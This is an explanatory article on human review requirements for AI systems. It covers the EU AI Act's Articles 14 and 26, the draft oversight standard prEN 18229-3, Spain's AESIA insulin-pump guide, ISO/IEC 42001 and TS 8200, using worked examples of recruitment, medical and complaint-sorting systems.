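# Human review requirements for AI systems in standards and incident-response guidance

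## What human review means and which documents call for it

Human review of an AI system means that a person examines a particular output, action or incident and can change the result. It is one part of human oversight, which covers all the ways people monitor, understand, correct or stop such a system. Requirements for human review now appear in laws, technical standards, government guidance and companies' own rules. They differ in what the reviewer must do, and even more in whether they are binding.

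Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and an AI system scores their CVs and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the EU's main AI law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk, the category with the strictest product requirements.

The recruiter can do several different things with that list. Tracking the scores over several weeks is monitoring. The recruiter might notice that applicants with a gap in their work history keep landing near the bottom, but noticing this doesn't change anyone's result. Review begins when the recruiter opens application 212, reads it and decides whether its score is right. If the system has drafted rejection emails and cannot send them until the recruiter agrees, that agreement is approval, and the point where the system waits is an approval gate. Moving number 212 onto the shortlist despite its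 ranking is an override. If the problem with career gaps is serious, the recruiter, or somebody with more authority, can stop the system and have people sort the applications by hand.

A person can have one of these powers without the others. A recruiter who can override scores one at a time may have no way to switch the tool off. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on a batch of 380 emails has passed them through an approval gate but may not have reviewed any of them. The AI Act's oversight provision, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers monitoring, overriding and stopping, but doesn't generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect.

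### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must act before the result takes effect. For example, a hiring system's rejection emails wait in a queue until a recruiter releases them. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, so the emails go out every hour unless the recruiter pulls one back. If the recruiter does nothing, the in-the-loop system delays every email, while the on-the-loop system keeps sending them, including any sent by mistake.

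People use terms such as "human in the loop" loosely. *Humans in the loop*, an editorial by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, applies the term to any process that integrates human oversight, intervention and collaboration into an automated decision-making system. This covers both systems that wait for a person before acting and systems that don't, so a policy that promises "a human in the loop" may leave open which kind it means.

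The ranked list doesn't fit neatly under either label. Suppose the recruiter reads the top 20 applications and invites six people to interview. A person made the decision for those 20, but the other 380 were rejected because of their ranking, without anyone opening their files. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, addresses this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It says that a person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect made the process automated. This tendency to rely too much on a machine's output is called automation bias. Where staff lean heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to oversee the system as if it ran autonomously. A vendor's description of the ranking tool as "decision support" therefore does little to establish whether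 a person is making the decisions.

### Who writes the documents, and who has to follow them

| Kind of document | Who writes it | Must anyone follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures | Yes, everyone within its scope |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | No, but following one that the EU's Official Journal cites brings a presumption of conformity with the law |
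| Voluntary international standard | International bodies such as ISO and IEC, through committees of experts | No, unless a contract or a law makes it compulsory |
| Government guidance | Regulators and public agencies | Usually not, though it may show what an authority expects to see |
| Industry framework | Trade associations, non-profits or groups of companies | No, unless a company commits to it, for example in a contract |
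| Company rule | The company itself | Its staff, and contractors who have agreed to it |

The second row causes the most confusion. A harmonised standard is a technical document, written by CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, that supports a particular EU law. The European Commission says in its published answers on AI standards that its officials observe the drafting meetings but do not write the text. After publication, the Commission assesses the standard against the law, and only a citation in the Official Journal gives it legal effect. The Commission has requested standards on ten subjects, including human oversight. As of October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had been published, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps up to date. A company designing a review step for a high-risk system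 therefore has the text of the law but, so far, no finished harmonised standard on how to apply it.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that helps organisations set up a management system for AI, does not fill the gap by itself. The European Commission found that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new European standard instead. An employer whose supplier follows ISO/IEC 42001 knows something about how the supplier runs its business, but can't infer that the ranking tool meets the Act.

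The EDPS paper is guidance from an official authority and has plenty of practical advice, but the EDPS expressly disclaims any legal interpretation in it. A compliance team that quotes it as a rule is mistaken about its status.

### "Shall", "should" and "may"

Under ISO's drafting guidance, "shall" in a standard marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility or capability.

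If a standard states that "a trained recruiter shall review each rejection before the applicant receives it," an employer that skips the review has not met the standard. If the verb is "should", the employer can skip the review and still conform. "May" only permits the review, which matters if another clause would otherwise rule it out. "Can" means only that the recruiter is able to do the review, for instance because the software has a button for it. A summary that paraphrases all four versions as "the standard calls for human review" omits whether the review is mandatory, which matters most to an auditor.

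The force of a requirement depends on both its verb and the kind of document it appears in. In a voluntary standard, "shall" binds only those who have chosen, or agreed with someone else, to follow the standard, while in the operative part of a law it binds everyone the law covers. Article 14 of the AI Act opens with the rule that high-risk systems "shall" allow effective oversight by people. *Recital 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has nearly the same sentence with "should". Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They help readers interpret the law but create no duties of their own, so someone who quotes only the recital would mistake a legal duty for advice.

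A "should" isn't always safe to ignore either. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) warn in the German newsletter *KANBrief* that in a dispute, judges and contract partners may still expect a company to have known and followed a standard's non-binding content. They advise drafting committees to decide whether a provision is necessary and, if it isn't, to consider leaving it out.

### Five questions for any review requirement

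The documents use different verbs and take different legal forms, but they have to deal with the same practical matters. They can be compared on five questions.

1. Which cases need review? For the recruiter it could be every rejection, only the borderline scores, or only the cases where an applicant complains. The EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, ties the answer to risk. Processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk needs formal and fail-safe oversight, and lower-risk uses may justify something lighter.

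2. Who reviews? A text may refer simply to "a human", or it may call for a designated person with particular training and authority. Training is easy to overlook. In the Basque Country, by the EDPS's account, police officers and judges reportedly often lacked the training to interpret scores from a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner.

3. When does the review take place, and how long does the reviewer have? It can come before the result takes effect, while the system runs, or afterwards. Under EU data protection law, some automated decisions need a person's involvement from the start, while for others a person steps in only when the individual affected asks. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output does harm. It adds that different judgements take different amounts of time.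 Checking that a photograph shows somebody driving is quick; deciding whether the driver is committing an offence takes longer.

4. What information and power does the reviewer have? Between 2014 and 2019 Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Its advisers had formal authority to override the result. In practice, the EDPS reports, they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, the system's outputs were hard to check against individual cases, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

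5. What record remains? A bare log entry that the recruiter clicked "approve" proves very little about what the recruiter read. The law firm DLA Piper, summarising the EDPS checklist, mentions logs, performance indicators, appeal mechanisms and an analysis of root causes after failures. The firm also describes how projects go wrong: the governance document keeps a person "in the loop" while the real workflow leaves that person short of time and information.

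These five questions do not identify every case of ineffective oversight. The EDPS draws on work by Sterz and colleagues, who set four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer needs a means to intervene, the relevant information, the agency to use both, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risk. The last condition is hard to write into a requirement. A scheme like Australia's Robodebt, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, could satisfy all five questions on paper. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices and, in theory, could override them, but management set targets that favoured volume over accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

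### When the EU duties start

As of December 2026, the AI Act's oversight requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The original start date was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and replaced it with two later ones:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring.
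- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety legislation already regulates, which Annex I lists.

Both dates apply to human oversight, according to the note at the head of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The lawmakers' stated reasons were delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities to supervise the rules. CEN and CENELEC had missed a deadline of April 2025 and then a second one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament.

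The requirements do not apply to every system from the same date. Under the new EU regulation, a provider (the party that develops a system and sells it under its own name) may keep selling a model with no additional obligations if it lawfully put at least one unit on the market before the Act's cut-off date. This exemption ends if the design changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a CV-ranking tool well after December 2027 that never had to meet the oversight requirement. A July 2026 timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives a deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities and 31 December 2030 for components of certain large EU databases and other large-scale IT systems (FPF, 2026).

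In the meantime, data protection law still constrains employers. DLA Piper points out that it has long treated human intervention as a key safeguard when organisations make automated decisions about individuals.

A search for current US guidance on human review needs both "artificial intelligence" ("AI") and "superintelligence" ("SI"). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to replace the first term with the second. Existing legal definitions stay the same, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department has extended the change to websites, speeches and job titles while keeping legal language and historical records. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence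 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some other agencies still writing "AI" in early December. AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but on a federal page about human review, "SI" will usually mean ordinary AI.

### Four approaches

Human review takes four main forms in these documents. The EU AI Act treats oversight as a capability of the product, so the provider of the ranking tool must ensure that a person can understand, override and stop it. ISO/IEC standards and the voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency, leave each organisation to design its own review process. Guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, calls for approval before high-impact actions, which in the recruiter's case would hold back the rejection emails. Incident-response guidance calls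 for a person to decide whether to take the tool offline after something has gone wrong.

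## Oversight as a capability built into the product: the EU AI Act and its draft standard

The EU AI Act treats human oversight as a capability of the product. The best argument for this is that only the provider can build some of the features oversight depends on. An employer that buys a CV-ranking tool can train its recruiters, give them enough time and tell them when to override a score, but only the provider can add a stop button or make the tool show why it ranked an application near the bottom. These features are also much easier to add before the tool goes on sale than after several hundred employers have installed it. If the duty began only when the tool was already in use, it would fall on employers, who couldn't add the features themselves.

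The argument is stronger when many employers use the same product. If the display hides the reasons for a score, recruiters at all those employers have the same problem, and one change by the provider solves it for all of them. An authority can also examine one product more easily than several hundred HR departments.

Similarly, under Recital 73 of the Act, as it appears on euaiact.com, the provider should identify the oversight measures before the system goes on sale. Where appropriate, these measures should guarantee that the system responds to its human operator and has built-in limits that it cannot override, and a buyer would struggle to add either of those later.

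However, the provider doesn't run the workplace. A better design might have made the Polish job-seeker algorithm easier to check, but it could not have reduced the advisers' workloads or stopped managers from discouraging overrides. The Act therefore covers what the provider builds and plans before sale in Article 14, and what the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, does afterwards in Article 26.

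### An example: the insulin pump

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guide to Article 14 that applies the rules to two invented systems. One proposes how much aid a family in need should receive. The other is a smart insulin pump, which is a harder case for the rules because a wrong dose can harm somebody within hours.

The pump collects the patient's blood values, and the AI system proposes the next dose. A doctor confirms or adjusts the dose, and the patient then fills the pump with that amount and injects it. If a medical technology firm makes the pump and a clinic uses it with its patients, the firm is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. AESIA considers a case in which a physical fault in the device distorts the blood values and the system proposes the wrong dose. If no doctor checks that dose, the patient will inject it.

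Many automated pumps in use today adjust the insulin dose every few minutes without waiting for a doctor. AESIA's pump is slower and much easier to supervise, so nearly every rule in Article 14 is harder to apply to the faster pumps.

The guide, which AESIA developed in a Spanish pilot scheme for trying out the Act, isn't legally binding. Its current version dates from 10 December 2025, before the Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the oversight duties. Because the pump is a medical device, the duties would presumably apply to it from the later of the two new dates, 2 August 2028.

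### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1, in the text that the European Commission publishes, sets a general duty for the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This includes the human-machine interface, meaning the screens, alarms and controls people use to work with the system. Thorough testing before launch is therefore not enough if the doctor can't follow what the pump is doing in routine use.

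For the pump, AESIA wants the interface to suit three groups. Doctors need medical detail that shows whether the doses are having the right effect. Technicians need the same information in technical terms. Patients need their doses explained in plain language, much as a doctor would explain them at a check-up. If only the firm's engineers could read the dashboard, the people best placed to notice that something is wrong with a patient couldn't use it.

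Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. For example, a patient who has just eaten a large meal might take the proposed dose before the doctor has confirmed it. The firm doesn't intend this, but has to plan for it because it is easy to predict.

Under the same paragraph, oversight matters particularly where risks remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and data quality. Those requirements still apply when there is human oversight, so the firm can't sell an inaccurate pump on the ground that a doctor will check each dose.

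Under paragraph 3, the measures have to match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. They come in two types, and a provider may use either or both:

- Measures that the provider builds into the system, where this is technically feasible. The pump could have a maximum dose, and a lock that opens only when the doctor has confirmed the amount.
- Measures that the provider identifies before sale and the deployer then carries out. The firm could specify that a doctor must be on call to answer alarms within 20 minutes.

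In both cases the provider has to work out what the supervision should consist of. A manual that only tells the clinic to "use the pump under medical supervision" leaves that work to the clinic, which is hard to reconcile with the text. AESIA's guide leaves the choice of autonomy level to the deployer, but the provider supplies the technical means, so in practice a clinic can choose only among the modes that the provider has built.

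Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable the people in charge of oversight to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. The pump's doctor should know, for instance, which sensor faults produce false readings and what these look like on the screen.
- (b) They must be able to stay aware of automation bias.
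- (c) They must be able to interpret the output correctly. AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which show what would have had to be different for the system to propose another dose.
- (d) They must be able to decide not to use the system at all, or to disregard, override or reverse a particular output.
- (e) They must be able to intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

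Point (b) concerns awareness of automation bias rather than freedom from it. A doctor can know about the bias and still approve the fortieth dose of the evening without checking it properly. To address this, AESIA describes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The provider supplies the function, but it works only in a test environment because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. AESIA says a system "may" include this mode, so a pump without it could still comply.

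What counts as a "safe state" in point (e) depends on the system. A CV-ranking tool is safe when it is off, because recruiters can read the applications themselves. A patient who depends on an insulin pump can become seriously ill without insulin, so a stop button that only cuts off the supply creates a new danger. A safe state for the pump might be a fixed schedule that the doctor set in advance, or a loud alarm and a switch to manual injections. AESIA wants every system to have a means of immediate deactivation alongside a business continuity plan, which for the pump would keep the treatment going.

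### The two-person check for biometrics

Paragraph 5 is much stricter than the rest. It applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically from a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. If a camera at a stadium entrance matches a visitor with somebody on a list of banned fans, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the match before the stadium acts on it.

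The separate check does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception depends on a law, so a police force can't decide for itself that the check is disproportionate. Still, the exception covers some uses where a false match could do the most damage, for example by leading to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

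### What the clinic has to do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's legal obligations. Three of its provisions, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, matter most for reviewers. The clinic must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the pump according to the instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It otherwise remains free to organise its own staff and resources.

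A clinic could easily fail each of these conditions. A nurse who may phone a doctor about a suspicious dose but may not withhold it lacks authority, and a doctor who has full authority but has never seen the pump's alarm screen lacks training. The Act doesn't define "support", but it's hard to see how one doctor could have enough of it while answering alarms from 300 patients during a day of scheduled operations.

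The clinic also has to monitor the pump in operation. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, adds that the clinic must check that the input data suits the pump's purpose and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. Suspending use is a much bigger step than overriding a single output, as a doctor does when changing one patient's dose from 8 units to 5. If the same sensor fault appears in a dozen patients, the clinic may have to stop using the pump for all of them, and the doctor who noticed the fault may not be senior enough to order that. It would help the clinic to decide in advance who can.

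The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties start on the same dates as the provider's.

### Review has to be possible, but the Act rarely makes it compulsory

Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, but it doesn't generally require anyone to look at each output. If the pump has a clear display, a working override and a safe way to stop, the provider may have met its duty even if the clinic's doctors look at only one proposed dose in ten. The clinic might have broken Article 26, but only if those doctors lacked training, authority or support, or if the clinic had departed from the instructions.

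Article 26 obliges the clinic to use the pump according to the firm's instructions. If those instructions say that a doctor must confirm every dose, the clinic has a legal duty to follow them. Two clinics with pumps from different firms could therefore have different review duties under the same law. The biometric rule in paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that itself requires a human check before anyone acts.

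AESIA goes further than the Act by usually recommending a human in the loop for high-risk systems, meaning that a person validates each action. It places both the pump and the aid-granting system in this category. It has reservations about a human on the loop, which it defines as intervention after the system has acted, because some harm to people's rights is hard to reverse. This is sensible advice for a pump that proposes a few doses a day, but a compliance team would be wrong to quote it as the content of Article 14.

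Per-dose approval also doesn't scale. A pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes 288 decisions per patient per day. A clinic with 100 such patients would have to approve 28,800 decisions a day, or one every three seconds, day and night. AESIA concedes that people often can't intervene in every action because there are too many. Requiring approval for each dose would mean giving up the faster pump, and probably the steadier blood sugar that patients wanted it for. The Act allows other kinds of oversight in such cases, but its language is much vaguer as a result.

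### The draft standard: prEN 18229-3

Technical standards are meant to turn the AI Act's language into engineering requirements. In its *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025), dated 23 June, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems. The one for human oversight is prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a draft.

The draft has only recently become a separate document. In February 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, prEN 18229-1 still covered human oversight, together with logging and transparency. In March, Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), registered a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By August, Part 3 covered only human oversight. Older guidance, including AESIA's guide and VDE's summary,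 therefore refers readers to Part 1 for human oversight, although CEN's May 2026 draft of that part, *AI trustworthiness framework*, now covers only logging.

DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). As of early December 2026, the outcome of the enquiry does not appear to be public. A poor result wouldn't necessarily stop the draft from becoming a standard. ETUC reported that the draft on quality management, prEN 18286, failed its enquiry vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. Yet by October, the only harmonised standard published for the Act was on quality management.

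A bigger worry is that firms may have little time to design their products around the final text of the oversight standard. CEN submitted the logging draft to enquiry on 28 May 2026 and lists 30 May 2027 as its publication date. At the same pace, the oversight standard would be published in August 2027, less than four months before the first high-risk duties begin. The Commission would then still have to cite it in the Official Journal before it gave providers a presumption of conformity. This is only a rough projection, based on the schedule of a related draft.

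DIN sells the draft from €105.20, and only its contents list and a short statement of its scope are freely available. The clause titles show which subjects a provider will have to deal with, but not whether a clause uses "shall" or "should", or sets any number that the provider has to reach.

### From risk scenarios to reaction times

The contents list from DIN first ties oversight to risk management. The provider would identify risk scenarios, set a reaction timeframe, and select and document measures. Other headings cover cases where real-time human intervention is not technically feasible, "overload and conflict", and the review of oversight assignments.

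The scenarios link this draft to prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management. Its free sample, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and checks throughout the system's life whether the controls work. VDE describes human oversight as one of those controls, which the provider must implement and verify. For the pump, a hazard might be a sensor that reads too high. The system then proposes too much insulin, the doctor confirms it, and the resulting harm is a dangerous fall in blood sugar.

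The risk-management draft also has a clause on a "hierarchy of risk control", but the free sample ends before it. ISO 14971, the medical-device standard from which the draft borrows a definition, puts safer design first and information for users last. A similar order here would favour a maximum dose built into the pump over a warning to the doctor. The two drafts still need minor corrections. CEN-CENELEC lists Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework as an essential reference under its old title, which includes human oversight, although that subject has moved to Part 3.

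In plain terms, a reaction timeframe is the time a person has to act before the harm occurs. An example with invented numbers shows why it should be considered together with overload. A patient has injected too much insulin because of a faulty reading, and their blood sugar will become dangerously low in 40 minutes. The alert reaches the doctor after 5 minutes, and the doctor needs another 20 to open the record, understand the problem and reach the patient by phone. That leaves 15 minutes to spare.

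Suppose two patients have the same fault at the same moment. The doctor deals with them one after the other and reaches the second patient after 45 minutes, five minutes too late. The alarm, the display and the doctor are the same as before, and the doctor did nothing wrong. A provider that tests its alert with one patient at a time would conclude that the oversight works.

A doctor can't realistically approve each of the faster pump's adjustments as it happens. The clause on infeasible real-time intervention is presumably meant for cases like this. The firm could limit how much insulin the pump may deliver in an hour, have it sound an alarm when blood sugar falls too quickly, and give the doctor a weekly record to review. Whether this combination would satisfy the draft depends on wording that isn't public.

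### Three kinds of measure, and who carries them out

The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories. In retrospective review, the pump's doctor would examine the past week's doses. In alert-triggered intervention, the doctor would step in when the system raises an alarm. In continuous monitoring, someone would watch the patients' values as they come in. These categories suit different dangers. A weekly review could reveal that the pump consistently gives one patient slightly too much, but it would come too late to prevent an overdose earlier that week.

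None of the three headings mentions approval before each output takes effect, which AESIA recommends for its own pump. The clauses might still allow for it, and a provider could build it in anyway. But the contents list fits the reading of Article 14 in which review must be possible but doesn't have to happen every time.

A separate part of the draft covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. Its headings include the conditions for doing so, notifications, and "limitations on residual risk", which is the risk that remains after the provider's own controls. This last heading suggests that a provider may not be able to leave unlimited risk for the clinic's doctors to catch. Such a limit would be one of the most useful parts of the standard, because a provider can always save money by writing "a doctor must check" instead of building a better sensor. The heading doesn't show how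 strict the limit would be.

The draft also has clauses on training material for designated persons (the people assigned to oversight) and on helping them interpret outputs. The final clauses cover the instructions for use and the technical documentation. The instructions are probably the most important result for the clinic, since it has to follow them.

### Disregard, override, reverse, stop

Article 14 lists disregarding, overriding and reversing an output in a single phrase. The draft has a separate clause for each, and another on "safe state transition". The definitions are not public, but the ordinary meanings of the words differ enough to matter to a designer. The table applies those ordinary meanings to both of AESIA's systems.

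| Function | Insulin pump | Aid-granting system |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | The doctor ignores the proposed dose and decides from the patient's record | The official sets the proposal aside and assesses the family from its file |
| Override | The doctor changes 8 units to 5 before the patient takes the dose | The official changes €300 to €450 before granting the aid |
| Reverse | The doctor can cancel a confirmed dose until the injection, and afterwards can only treat its effects | The official corrects the decision later and pays the difference |
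| Safe state | The patient follows a fixed plan or injects manually, and an alarm informs the clinic | The system stops making proposals and officials decide without it |

Nobody can take back a dose once the pump has injected it. An official who underpaid a family in March can correct most of the error in April, although the family may have gone without something in between. The pump therefore needs stronger protection before the dose than the aid system needs before the payment, which is roughly what Article 14 means by measures that match the risk.

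Records help show whether people use these functions. AESIA wants the system to log both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person finally chose. If the clinic's doctors have confirmed 4,000 doses without changing any, the pump's proposals may be very good, or the doctors may be confirming them without reading the screen. The log can't show which is true, but it gives the clinic a reason to find out. For hazards that can lead to irreversible harm, CEN's logging draft would require providers to plan for logs that last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it.

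### Reviewer independence

Judging by their titles, the clauses on biometrics are more concrete than the rest. One concerns "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". In the stadium, the software would presumably hold back a match until people have reviewed it, which is an approval gate inside the product. Other clauses cover the review interface, documentation and the reviewers' competence.

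The draft standard also has a clause on mechanisms for reviewer independence. Article 14 requires the two people to verify the match "separately", but a poorly designed interface can easily prevent this. If the second guard sees a green tick and the words "confirmed by Anna" next to the photograph, they may simply agree with her. A better design would hide the first guard's answer until the second has entered one, and could show each guard the original image before the database photograph. The logging draft has a matching clause on the people involved in such reviews, so an investigator should be able to confirm afterwards that two people took part.

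### Are "effective" and "appropriate" too vague to test?

Critics object that a provider can't test a product against words like these. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, found it unclear how to meet Article 14, though they were writing about the proposal, not the final Act. The EDPS warns that simplistic assumptions about oversight can leave obligations unclear or short of detail. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, writes of the requirement for a competent person in the loop, "Nobody says how exactly to do that or enforce it."

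Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to someone and lists what that person needs, but it leaves the choice of person to the deployer. McClune's further complaint, that nobody specifies who the person is, is therefore only half right. If the law named a job title, that title would have to fit clinics, banks and border posts.

The usual reply to criticism of Article 14's wording is that the law states the aim and the standard supplies the tests. The legislators evidently planned it this way, since the European Union describes standards in the Digital Omnibus as providing "technical solutions" for providers of high-risk systems. This reply works well for much of what Article 14 covers. A tester can press the pump's stop button 500 times and count how often the pump reaches a safe state. A tester can also check that an override changes the dose, that an alarm arrives within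 a set time, and that the stadium's software never releases a match after only one confirmation.

According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance methods cannot easily test whether people oversee an AI system effectively. If the firm uses AESIA's forced-error mode to give doctors 200 proposed doses, 10 of them deliberately wrong, and the doctors catch 7, Article 14 has no pass mark for deciding whether the oversight is effective. The draft risk-management standard requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but CEN-CENELEC states that the draft does not specify acceptable risk levels. Unless the oversight standard sets its own threshold, the firm will choose the pass mark it has to meet.

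The draft goes further than the Act by including a clause on testing for automation bias. According to DIN's page numbers, the whole clause is on page 21, which also contains the clause on awareness of the bias and the start of the one on interpreting outputs. It therefore can't contain a long protocol, although it may refer to methods elsewhere. So the reply to the critics is probably right about functions but premature about human performance, at least until the final text is out.

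Even a good test by the provider may not reflect the conditions in which the system is used. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page by the British standards body BSI, the draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The firm might test its pump with rested doctors in a quiet room, while the clinic might use it at three in the morning with one doctor for two wards. A clinic that wants to know whether its night shift catches bad doses has to test that itself. AESIA recommends that deployers run the forced-error mode before they start using a system, and again as training for the staff who will oversee it.

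## Oversight as a process each organisation sets for itself: ISO/IEC standards and the NIST framework

The clinic has to test its own night shift because nobody else knows what that shift is like. The same reasoning supports the much broader approach of having each organisation judge its own risks, choose the reviews it needs, write them down and improve them when they fail.

A hypothetical energy company uses an AI system to sort 1,000 customer complaints each working day. The system marks 50 as urgent, and someone phones those customers within the hour. Another 700 go into a queue that staff answer within five days. The system closes the remaining 250 with an automatic reply and a link to a help page. How many of these complaints should a person check, and when?

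A legislator would struggle to answer that. Checking all 1,000 would mean sorting them by hand again, and most mistakes are trivial, such as a billing question that waits a few days too long. But a few are serious. Someone whose father needs an oxygen machine at home might complain about repeated power cuts and get the link to the help page. The energy company knows which households depend on medical equipment, how many staff it has on a Monday morning and which complaints the system tends to get wrong. An online shoe shop using the same software could reasonably check almost nothing, so one rule for both would waste the shop's time or put the energy company's customers at risk.

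Detailed rules are also slow to write. Work on ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a planned guide to human oversight, began in August 2023, and the guide was still a draft in late May 2026, according to its German listing. The energy company might replace its software twice in that time, and it can change its own review rule in an afternoon. The AI Act probably wouldn't settle the matter either, since sorting ordinary complaints doesn't appear to be a high-risk use.

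### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

The main standard of this kind is ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known by its number, ISO/IEC 42001. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, and it covers how they manage AI rather than how a particular product must work. Its general clauses use "shall", so an organisation that wants to conform has to meet them. For the energy company, the steps that matter most for review are these:

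1. Top management sets an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
2. The company sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
3. It assesses what could go wrong, how likely this is, and what the consequences would be for the company, for individuals and for society.
4. It decides which controls it needs. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, so a weekly check of closed complaints would count.
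5. It compares its choice with the list of controls in Annex A to make sure that it hasn't missed a necessary one. It can add controls that aren't on the list.
6. It records the result in a statement of applicability.
7. The designated managers approve the plan and accept the risk that remains.

A separate clause requires the organisation to assess how the system could affect people, including through foreseeable misuse. Later clauses cover monitoring, internal audit, management review and corrective action.

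An outsider would look first in the statement of applicability for a company's position on human review. It lists the controls the company considers necessary, with a justification for each control included or excluded. The company can exclude a control because its risk assessment doesn't show a need for it, or because no outside rule requires it. An entry might read, "Human check before a complaint is closed: excluded. A wrongly closed complaint causes minor inconvenience, and the customer can write again."

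That entry has the right form, even though it omits the oxygen machine. It is useful because somebody had to write the reason down, so a colleague or an auditor can now dispute it. Customers may never be able to, because the company only has to make its controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

Even when an organisation includes a control, it may not have the effect that the organisation intended or assumed, as ISO/IEC notes in its definition of the term. For example, a team leader might click through 25 closed complaints in four minutes.

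European standards bodies have adopted the 2023 version of ISO/IEC 42001, and Slovenia's institute published its edition in May 2026. The "EN" now in front of the number marks it as a European standard, but doesn't by itself bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Where the text on human reviewers belongs

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 takes up four pages, and Annex B has 25 pages of guidance on implementing Annex A's controls. Annex B is the place to start looking for text on human reviewers and their authority to override, most likely at B.9.3, which covers objectives for the responsible use of AI. In a table matching its own framework to the final draft of the standard, NIST links B.9.3, among other passages, to an outcome on roles and responsibilities for overseeing AI systems.

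Not everything in Annex B is compulsory, although ISO/IEC labels the annex "normative". In ISO documents, an organisation must take a normative annex into account to conform, while an informative annex is background. Clause 6.1.3, which links to the annex, requires the organisation only to "consider the guidance in Annex B".

The text on reviewers is therefore guidance. The energy company has to consider the guidance when designing the relevant controls, and should be able to show an auditor that it did. It doesn't have to appoint a reviewer or give anyone the power to override the system. A vendor that writes "ISO/IEC 42001 requires human reviewers with override authority" misstates a recommendation as a requirement.

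### What "control" means in ISO/IEC TS 8200

A team leader with the authority to reopen a complaint can't do so if the software has no function for it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, covers this technical side of oversight. "TS" stands for technical specification, a document ISO and IEC use for subjects that aren't yet ready for a full international standard.

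TS 8200 uses "control" in its engineering sense, where someone monitors a system's output, compares it with what they expected and corrects the difference. For example, a manager might notice that the number of closed complaints has jumped from 250 to 600 in a day and change the settings. For this to work, the system must show its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A dashboard without working buttons would fail the second requirement.

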